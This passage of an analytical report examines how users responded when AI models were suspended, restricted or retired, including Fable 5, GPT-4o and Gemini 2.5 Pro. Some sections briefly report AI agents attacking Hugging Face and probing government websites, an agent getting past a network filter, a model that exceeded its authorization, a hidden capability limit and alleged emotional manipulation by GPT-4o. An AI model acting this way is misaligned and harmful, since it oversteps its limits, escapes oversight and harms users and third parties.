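The result was 1.4 percentage points in Fable 5's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect. The developers did not slow down during the suspension. Each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's launch and 5.2 after its return.

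For these people the suspension seems to have been a manageable nuisance, but merge rates are a crude measure of what they lost. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Even before Fable 5 existed, the group merged about 93% of its pull requests within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise the figure. A programmer who spent a frustrating extra hour getting Opus 4.8 to solve a problem, then merged the result, would look as productive as before.

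The low use of Fable 5 after its return is hard to interpret too. Anthropic initially let subscribers spend only half their weekly usage limits on it, and Android Authority (2026) reported a plan to charge for it separately from July 8. Some developers may have decided Opus 4.8 was good enough, and others may have wanted Fable 5 but found it too expensive.

### Too little time to grow attached

The larger problem with the Fable 5 case is that the public had known the model for only three days. Few people could have formed a habit of working with it, let alone a relationship. Its users had also been relying on another model until that week, and many of them could still use the old one. Anthropic had told them that it hoped to restore Fable 5 soon. They had little reason to fight the suspension, so their patience is weak evidence of how people would react if a company suspended a model they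 had talked to every day for a year.

Later that summer, when users had spent more time with Fable 5 and had more to lose, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans and charge for it separately because the company was short of computing capacity. This would restrict access by price, from a date that users knew in advance. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, describes many people "losing sleep" trying to make the most of the model before the deadline. In mid-July, Anthropic dropped much of the plan and announced that from July 20 its more expensive subscriptions would include Fable 5, at half of their usage limits. Subscribers on the $20 plan still had to buy credits.

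Willison attributes the change to competition, above all from OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol. He doubted that people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model when a rival offered an equally attractive one. On his account, the threat of losing customers brought about the change in July, which the open letter in June had not clearly done. The people losing sleep seem to have valued what Fable 5 could do for them, so we can learn little about affection even from this episode.

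### Italy's halt of ChatGPT in 2023

An earlier suspension affected a product that people had used for longer. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to training on their personal data, and an age check.

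This order applied to people in a particular place, and a website can estimate where someone is from their internet address, so OpenAI could comply by blocking ChatGPT in one country. The American order was based on nationality and led Anthropic to cut off everyone. The wording of a government order can therefore determine how many people have a reason to protest, whatever they feel about the model.

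Italy's halt of ChatGPT lasted about four weeks, longer than the suspension of Fable 5, and began four months after ChatGPT's public release. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. The regulator still set conditions for the service's return, and OpenAI made changes to meet them. As with Fable 5, the known terms of the settlement concern the regulator's demands and contain no concession to users.

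Italian users lost all of ChatGPT, so their reactions could reflect either fondness for a particular model or reliance on chatbots in general. Hua makes a similar point about the economic studies of the Italian ban, which compare people who have AI with people who do not. In June 2026, Fable 5's users lost one model but kept access to closely related ones. This is a better test of attachment to a particular model, but almost nobody had had time to become attached to Fable 5.

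### Pauses that users could not feel

OpenAI paused work on several models in 2026 without taking anything away from ChatGPT users. In July it found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an Axios report, describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

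A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

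Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

These stops may have lost OpenAI a lot of time against its competitors, and outsiders have to take the company's word for how completely it stopped. But attachment could not interfere. People looking forward to GPT-6.1 Astra could be disappointed, but they had no conversations with it to lose and no work that depended on it. If OpenAI had found the same fault six months after release, it would have faced the same safety decision with millions of users already accustomed to the model.

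## Restricting who may use a model and for what

Many access restrictions resemble OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra because they withhold something people never had. From the start, the company releases the model only to some people or only for some purposes. Restrictions that take away something people already use are a much better test of attachment.

### Models that most people never received

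The simplest technique is to give access only to approved partners. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company decided against a general release because of the jump in capabilities, according to the model's system card, its published safety report. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

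The public lost nothing it had been using. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, and released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after the first announcement, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, so the wider access is not evidence that complaints influenced the company. In late November 2026, Anthropic still limited the latest Mythos model to vetted organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

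A government can also influence who may use a model. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the US order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, OpenAI limited access to its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20. Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that customers first needed government clearance, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved them one by one.

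OpenAI objected to the arrangement and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. By mid-July, Sol was competing with Fable 5 for paying subscribers. But OpenAI had promised on the first day to release the model more widely "in the coming weeks", so it opened up more or less on schedule, and here too the people waiting had not lost anything.

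### Public models with some abilities withheld

A company can also release a model to everyone but hold back part of what it can do. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers cover hacking, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competitor. When they flag a request, an older model answers it instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

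Anthropic can remove each safeguard separately. Security partners received the model with the hacking limits lifted, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the hacking limits but lifted those on biology and chemistry.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology classifier crude, and at first it caught almost every question on the subject. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff then rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In the company's own tests, the August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

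Anthropic doesn't attribute the change to complaints, and had told users in June that it would narrow these safeguards. In July it also gave frustrated customers an alternative, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents that model as an answer to some of the complaints about Fable 5, partly because Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt less often.

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld some of GPT-6 Astra's functions from the public. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities, which ordinary users had never had, for a small group of testers.

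OpenAI said it planned to loosen Astra's safeguards and widen access. If a company announces a strict limit and a plan to relax it on the same day, outsiders can't easily tell whether a later relaxation is a concession to public attachment or part of the plan.

### The limit that Fable 5's users could not see

Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's restrictions so quickly that the reason for the change is fairly clear. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Users would still get a reply, with no sign that it had been weakened. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

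Criticism began within hours of the launch on June 9. Objections came from researchers who favor open models, former Anthropic employees, and some AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Nathan Lambert's complaint of lost access was about this limit, and he described having a rug pulled from under him, although the model was a day old. People can evidently experience a restriction as a loss when they expected access but have barely had it.

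By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic had been able to release the model quickly while flagging few harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff". It would instead send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notify users each time.

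The protests led Anthropic to disclose the restriction but not to lift it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. The new version may have inconvenienced more people, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. Public pressure produced this concession, but attachment had little to do with it, because the critics were defending the principle that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask.

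### Age limits on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that the company advertises "AI that feels alive", so users seem likely to become attached. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats with these characters for users under 18 by November 25. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, connects the decision to several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children.

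Character.AI gave teenagers nearly four weeks' notice before ending their open-ended chats. During that time it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, then to less, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. Afterwards they would have tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. A teenager who had confided in a character every evening would probably not have seen a video tool as a substitute.

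Unlike the people outside Project Glasswing, these users lost something they already had. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that some could be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they detached from a companion too quickly. Ending an attachment could cause this harm even if no one protested publicly.

The ban nevertheless took effect on the announced date. The strongest outside pressure favored the restriction. Families had sued the company, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but questioned how the company would check ages. Minors also have less power than most customers, because they can't vote and many don't control the money they spend. Adults kept their chats, so they had no loss of their own to protest.

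### The GPT-4o routing dispute

A company can also let users select a model but have another one answer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users. In September, some of them discovered that another model sometimes replied when they had chosen GPT-4o.

OpenAI had given some warning in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025. The company said that a router, software that decides which model handles a message, would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". It gave the example of a conversation showing "signs of acute distress". Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

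The Decoder reported that ChatGPT displayed no notice when this happened. Users found out from technical data attached to the replies. On September 27, a thread on X showed that some replies came from gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. Users also found signs of another hidden model, apparently for requests that might involve illegal activity.

The next day a user writing as Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges to find what triggered the switch. Lex had given the chatbot a persona called Nexus. A plain request to condense the last reply stayed with GPT-5, but when the request began with "That's amazing, Nexus", the safety model answered. The safety model also answered a friendly remark with no hint of distress and a question about how Nexus's opinion differed from the underlying model's. Lex concluded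 that the router intervened whenever a user treated the chatbot as someone to relate to.

This test is weaker than Lex claims. One person's conversations can't establish how the router treated everyone. The two requests to condense a reply differed in both the praise and the name, and either difference might have triggered the switch. Lex also ran the test on GPT-5, so it is only indirect evidence of what happened to people who had selected GPT-4o.

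But OpenAI soon confirmed part of the complaint. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley said OpenAI had begun testing a safety router that might switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a category far broader than acute distress. The router judged each message separately, so a switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked, but Turley did not explain why users had to ask or list what triggered a switch.

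On October 3, OpenAI updated a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress, and the router began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to it. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* reports that ChatGPT would still name the model only "when asked". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%. If those figures are right, people in distress got safer answers. The figures don't measure whether someone who had chosen GPT-4o for a painful conversation found another model's reply comforting.

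Opposition got users an explanation within a day, but it did not remove the router or produce an on-screen notice. The October update may have been coming anyway, since OpenAI had already announced 120 days of work on these features. The people affected had lost something they were paying for. Those who preferred GPT-4o for its warmth lost it in the conversations where warmth mattered most. Laurin and colleagues predicted that people would fight restrictions that are partial or uncertain. This one was both, because only some messages triggered it and users couldn't know in advance which ones would.

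### Whether restriction divides its opponents

Several of these cases fit the prediction that access restriction meets little resistance because it divides users. Adults on Character.AI kept their companions. The organizations inside Project Glasswing had no reason to campaign for those outside it, who had never become used to having the model. Opinion on OpenAI's router was also divided. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, while others accused the company of treating adults like children.

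Hidden restrictions weaken this effect. Users can tell whether a visible limit applies to them, but when a limit is hidden, anyone who gets a bad answer may wonder whether the model failed or the company weakened it. An estimate that only 0.03% of traffic is affected doesn't help, because users can't tell whether a particular reply belongs to that 0.03%. People whom the restriction never affects then have a reason to join the protest. Past experience can add to the suspicion. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly made changes that worsened Claude Code's performance.

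Two limits on Fable 5 suggest that the number of people affected does not decide how quickly Anthropic changes a restriction. The open limit on biology blocked almost every question in a major field of science, and Anthropic took about two months to narrow it. The hidden limit on AI development affected a tiny share of requests, and Anthropic stopped hiding it within a day.

The comparison between AI researchers and biologists is imperfect, though. AI researchers read system cards and have large audiences online, so they were well placed to embarrass Anthropic. Their main demand was also easy to meet, because Anthropic could add a notice and keep the restriction. Biologists wanted the model to answer their questions, and allowing that too early could have helped someone design a weapon.

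Secrecy has some advantages. Attackers learn less from a safeguard when they cannot tell that it has acted, and a notice that a safety system has taken over could feel like a rebuke to someone who has just admitted to being in despair. But a company could explain the general rule publicly without flagging every message, and OpenAI's description of the rule in early September was much narrower than the one Turley gave after users discovered the switch.

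Restriction also becomes harder when it removes something attached adults value. Replika, a companion app, removed erotic conversation in 2023 and restored it to some existing users after they protested. The claim that restriction provokes the least opposition therefore holds best when the limit is openly stated and the people it excludes never had access.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

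European law gives regulators a more direct way to limit a model. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Where "necessary and appropriate", the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. The Act allows fines for providers that don't comply with these requests.

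Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays, so free chatbots count.

Restricting a model's availability counts as an access restriction, for example a rule that only vetted companies may buy it. Withdrawal and recall are harder to classify, because the Act defines them for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to a system that businesses and public bodies already use, and means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing or recalling a model would be a retirement if it were permanent, or a suspension if the provider could bring the model back after fixing the fault.

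For a model that people use over the internet, the two would look almost identical, because there is no product to send back and in both cases the servers would stop serving customers in the EU. Recall would matter more where a business runs its own copy.

None of the three measures requires the developer to delete its own weights. The power also covers only the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep serving it elsewhere, as OpenAI kept serving ChatGPT in other countries when it blocked access in Italy in 2023. Globally, this would be an access restriction based on location, even if users in the EU experienced it as a retirement.

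Such a measure could come quickly. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft under which the Commission could keep a model off the market if the evidence at first sight points to an infringement (a prima facie finding). The draft also gives companies at least 14 days to comment in writing on preliminary findings. Users attached to the model would then face the same difficulty as Fable 5's customers did in June 2026, because a regulator would make the decision, not the company they pay.

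## Retiring a model from products

When a company retires a model on its own initiative, users can complain directly to the people who can reverse the decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it almost immediately after users complained. It removed the model again in February 2026 and did not reverse the decision.

ChatGPT's users had a long time to get used to GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between its launch in May 2024 and its final retirement from ChatGPT. It was the default model for the first 451 days, so people who never changed the settings were usually talking to it. Fable 5's users had three days with their model before it was suspended.

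### August 2025: a removal that lasted days

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without notice. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Users complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during a question-and-answer session he held on Reddit. 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that they called the new model dumber and begged for the old one. Altman soon agreed that subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, could keep choosing GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would watch use of the older models before deciding how long to keep them. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) puts the reversal within 24 hours of the removal. Willison had wondered in a blog post whether OpenAI might keep GPT-4o in its apps longer, and confirmed in an update to the post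 that it would.

OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers. Free users lost it for good on August 7, as Mint points out, though some of them had surely grown just as fond of it. OpenAI stood to lose income only from paying customers, so its choice fits the idea that customers have power when they can cancel. But serving an old model to everyone would also have cost far more than serving it to subscribers, so the choice doesn't prove that fear of cancellations determined who got the model back.

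Affection was only part of the reason users objected. Techzine reports that OpenAI also brought back o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini after complaints, though these models weren't known for warmth. Some subscribers evidently wanted a choice of tools. Altman also spoke of attachment and gave a reason for it that he called "heartbreaking": some users had told the company that nobody had ever supported them before.

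According to Nairametrics (2026), Altman also assured users that they would get ample notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o again.

### February 2026: two weeks' notice and no reversal

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13. Its main reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability that GPT-4o's defenders had asked for, with settings to adjust their tone, and that most people had moved to GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those that most people use.

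Many subscribers did not consider fifteen days ample notice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the removal, accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had promised. The complaint has some weight, because OpenAI's policy promises software developers at least six months' notice, about twelve times as long, before it withdraws a generally available model from the API.

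Subscribers posted screenshots of their cancellations, revived an old petition and filled the comments on a livestream by Altman. Futurism (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that thousands had formed an invitation-only Reddit community for GPT-4o's admirers. One user mourned the model as "part of my routine, my peace, my emotional balance". OpenAI retired the model on the planned date. On February 28, about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. One participant later wrote that the group had made its demands and left nothing behind.

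OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. This gave them seven more weeks with the model than people who used it as a companion. OpenAI did not present the extension as a response to the protest.

OpenAI had offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as substitutes for GPT-4o, saying it had improved them in response to GPT-4o's users. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so users who had switched to GPT-5.1 had to switch again.

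### How many people lost GPT-4o in February

OpenAI did not say what total its 0.1% figure was a share of. Some press reports took it as a share of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 800,000 people. But the figure covers people who chose GPT-4o on a given day, so daily users are the more natural base. Fortune (2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people.

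That number is probably lower than the number of people who used the model regularly. If 100,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, the number who chose it at least once in a week could be anywhere from 100,000, if they were the same people every day, to 700,000, if they were different people every day. Attached users presumably came back often, which would put the true number nearer the bottom of that range. Both ends of the range depend on the estimate of daily users, which is itself uncertain.

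Campaigners disputed the percentage itself. 量子位 describes a petition of February 2 whose organizers made two objections: free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all, and ChatGPT had for months switched people to GPT-5 automatically, so that they had to switch back by hand. The first objection is sound if OpenAI counted free users in the total. Suppose one user in twenty paid. Then 0.1% of all users would be

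$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.05} = 2\%$$

of those who were able to choose GPT-4o.

The second objection is harder to assess. A new default lowers the use of any old model, but mainly among people who don't mind which model they get. OpenAI's safety router sometimes had another model answer people who had selected GPT-4o. This may not have lowered the figure, since those people had still chosen GPT-4o, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI counted them. Even 2% of paying users would be a small minority.

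By a rough calculation, the holdouts could have cost OpenAI little revenue. If 100,000 people had each paid $20 a month and all of them had canceled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. In August 2025 it couldn't put such a limit on its losses, because it had just replaced the default model and couldn't yet know how many subscribers would leave.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
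|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Usage | ChatGPT's default model until that day | 0.1% of users a day by OpenAI's count; critics said the paywall and automatic switching lowered it |
| Substitutes in ChatGPT | GPT-5, launched the same day | Newer models with adjustable warmth and tone |
| The same model elsewhere | In the API | Older versions in the API; the version matching ChatGPT's ended four days later |
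| Lawsuits over harm | Just beginning | Several pending, including wrongful-death claims |
| Protest | Spontaneous, much of it aimed at Altman on Reddit | Organized, with a press release, petitions, cancellations and later a vigil |
| Outcome | Restored within days for paying users | No reversal; some organizations kept it in Custom GPTs until April 3 |

Notice could explain the difference. By restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI gave users the transition period it had skipped, and it later described the restoration that way. By February, subscribers had had six months to adjust, even if the formal notice was short.

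OpenAI may also have yielded less in February than in August because fewer people were affected. The group had shrunk from most of ChatGPT's users to a small number. Those who remained were probably more attached on average than those who complained in August, since people with weaker feelings had moved to other models. If so, the number of people affected influenced OpenAI more than the strength of their attachment.

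OpenAI's explanation is that the newer models were better substitutes, but the most attached users disagreed. Fortune reports that they did not feel the same rapport with GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Users who valued that reliance would have seen this change as a fault.

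The lawsuits are the hardest factor to weigh. According to 量子位, families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits, filed together in November, alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. By February, keeping the model in ChatGPT meant risking more lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement did not mention them, but a company being sued over a model has an obvious reason not to describe retiring it as a safety measure.

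Still, OpenAI left older versions of GPT-4o in the API and retired three less controversial models on the same day, which suggests that the lawsuits were not the whole explanation. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o in August even though it had already admitted, in a statement that Willison quotes, that the model had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". If safety counted for more in February, that may be because the lawsuits had made harm to users a financial risk.

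The August reversal also came during a troubled product launch. Many of the complaints were about GPT-5, and restoring GPT-4o was a quick way to calm subscribers while OpenAI worked on the new model. OpenAI had no launch of that size to protect in February.

All of these conditions changed between the two removals, so comparing the removals can't show which conditions mattered. To isolate the effect of notice, we would need a case where users had plenty of warning while the model was still very popular, and for the lawsuits, we would need an equally loved model that nobody had sued over.

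### A slower end in the API

OpenAI has been withdrawing GPT-4o's text versions from the API one or two at a time.

| Version | Notice | End of API service | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 3 months |
| The May 2024 snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 6 months |
| The August and November 2024 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | Due January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

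Of these, chatgpt-4o-latest mattered most to attached users, because it gave developers the version that ChatGPT was using. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu, writing in August 2026, found that it never had, and that the newest dated snapshot was from November 2024. After February 17, someone willing to learn the API and pay for each message could still use GPT-4o, but only as it had been more than a year before. GPT-4o is therefore a poor test of whether protest weakens when users can get the same model elsewhere.

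Attentive users had some warning. When OpenAI issued the retirement notice for chatgpt-4o-latest in November 2025, VentureBeat questioned how long GPT-4o would last in ChatGPT. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to gpt-5.1-chat-latest, which was itself gone by July 23, 2026.

The May 2024 snapshot had sentimental value because its name contains the date of GPT-4o's debut. As its shutdown approached, the campaign to save GPT-4o trended on X again. 量子位 wrote on October 11 that OpenAI had never responded to the campaigners' later demands, and there is no sign that it did so afterward. The shutdown seems to have gone ahead on time. Four days after the deadline, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI had taken a batch of old models offline on October 23 and that the official shutdown list included some GPT-4o versions. By November 18, OpenAI no longer listed the May 2024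 snapshot among its upcoming shutdowns.

OpenAI had meanwhile announced that it would retire the remaining two snapshots, with half the notice its policy promises. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. Versions of GPT-4o that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data, will stop working on the same day. The date had not changed as of December 4, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

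Developers barely protested, although a written policy supported them. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread about the January shutdown "without required notice" had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. This fits the theory that people protest less when they can switch. Large customers may also have complained privately to OpenAI's sales staff.

### The models retired alongside GPT-4o

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini come closest to a control group for GPT-4o. Ordinary subscribers lost all three models from ChatGPT on the same day, although press coverage of the retirement concentrated on GPT-4o. If attachment had been delaying GPT-4o's retirement in early 2026, we would expect OpenAI to have kept it available to those subscribers longer than the other two.

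OpenAI also scheduled GPT-4o's API shutdowns alongside those of other models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that OpenAI shut down o4-mini on October 23, the date it had also set for the oldest GPT-4o snapshot. GPT-4.1 and the last two GPT-4o snapshots are due to shut down on January 14. In the announcement, OpenAI did give GPT-4o's users an explanation and acknowledge their frustration, but it did neither for users of the other models.

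OpenAI had restored GPT-4.1 and o4-mini after the same wave of complaints in 2025, so the uproar over GPT-4o may explain some of the extra months those two models stayed available. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the second removal, when no such wave changed the company's decision, than about the first.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google once postponed the retirement of a model after users objected. The model was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in May 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked for at least one more month to redo prompts and tests. A reply on Google's behalf announced that the company was postponing the retirement "given the feedback". The loss users described was mostly practical, because their software depended on the preview version and the finished version gave different results.

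The planned shutdown of the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro later drew a protest more like the one over GPT-4o. In *Please reconsider the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro API*, a developer writing a Japanese-style horror game called the model a "primary creative partner". The developer said that other models misread the characters and could not reproduce its vocabulary or tension, and that the approaching shutdown caused daily anxiety. Work and attachment are hard to separate here, because the developer would miss a way of writing that the game depended on.

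*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* openly drew a parallel with GPT-4o, accused Google of luring people into dependence and asked it to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online. The reply in the thread expressed sympathy and recommended the official feedback form.

The model nevertheless lasted longer than users had expected. A Dutch developer's *Proposal* on the same forum gives its retirement date as June 17, 2026. By November 13, the date had moved to December 1, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, a thread on the forum of Retell AI, which makes software for AI phone agents, a user credited "community response" for a similar extension of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cited no statement from Google. Google describes its retirement dates as the earliest possible ones, so a delay of five and a half months doesn't necessarily mean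 that Google changed its plans. Without a stated reason from the company, this delay can't be counted as obstruction.

Google also planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1, so that applications would keep working, though the answers, speed and price would change. Some customers will not notice the retirement and so will not protest against it. Those who do notice may feel deceived, as ChatGPT's users did when they found another model answering in GPT-4o's place.

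### GPT-5.6 and a standing rule

In late November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying it will "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back" to free computing capacity. A rule like this makes it harder for the company to give in to resistance, because an exception for one model invites demands for the next. According to research on reactance, it should also make people less inclined to protest, because the loss looks certain.

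People still protested. Some threatened to cancel, and one called GPT-5.6 the last great writing model. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* reports that another compared the retirement to losing a friend, and that Reddit users suggested keeping old models in a separate menu, with usage limits or an extra charge if necessary. That would let the most attached users pay to keep the old models, but it would not help much if OpenAI's real constraint is a shortage of chips.

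GPT-4o's removals don't show whether February's outcome depended on advance notice or on the small number of holdouts. GPT-5.6's retirement may partly separate these explanations, because the model is recent and its users have about a month's notice. If many people still use it and OpenAI keeps to the December 23 date, a small number of holdouts would seem less necessary to explain February's outcome. If OpenAI gives in, a month's notice is evidently not enough to prevent a reversal.

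### What attachment bought

The protest of August 2025 gave paying subscribers about six more months of GPT-4o. By Wu's dates, the two removals were 190 days apart, and the model was unavailable for only the first few of those days. OpenAI had already removed the model and credited users' feedback for its return, so there is little doubt that their objections caused the delay. From late September, however, the safety router made access less valuable to the people who most wanted GPT-4o's company.

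OpenAI says it changed later models in response. This was also a concession, but an odd one for attached users, because the company then cited the changes as a reason for retiring GPT-4o.

The protests from January 2026 onward were better organized but produced no visible change in GPT-4o's retirement dates. The campaigners asked for less as they lost, and by July some were asking OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the model.

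## Destroying a model's weights

US regulators have made several companies destroy AI models, but none of those models was a popular chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, makes companies that built models on wrongly obtained data delete the models as well as the data. This remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement, after the ordinary legal remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits.

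### Three FTC orders

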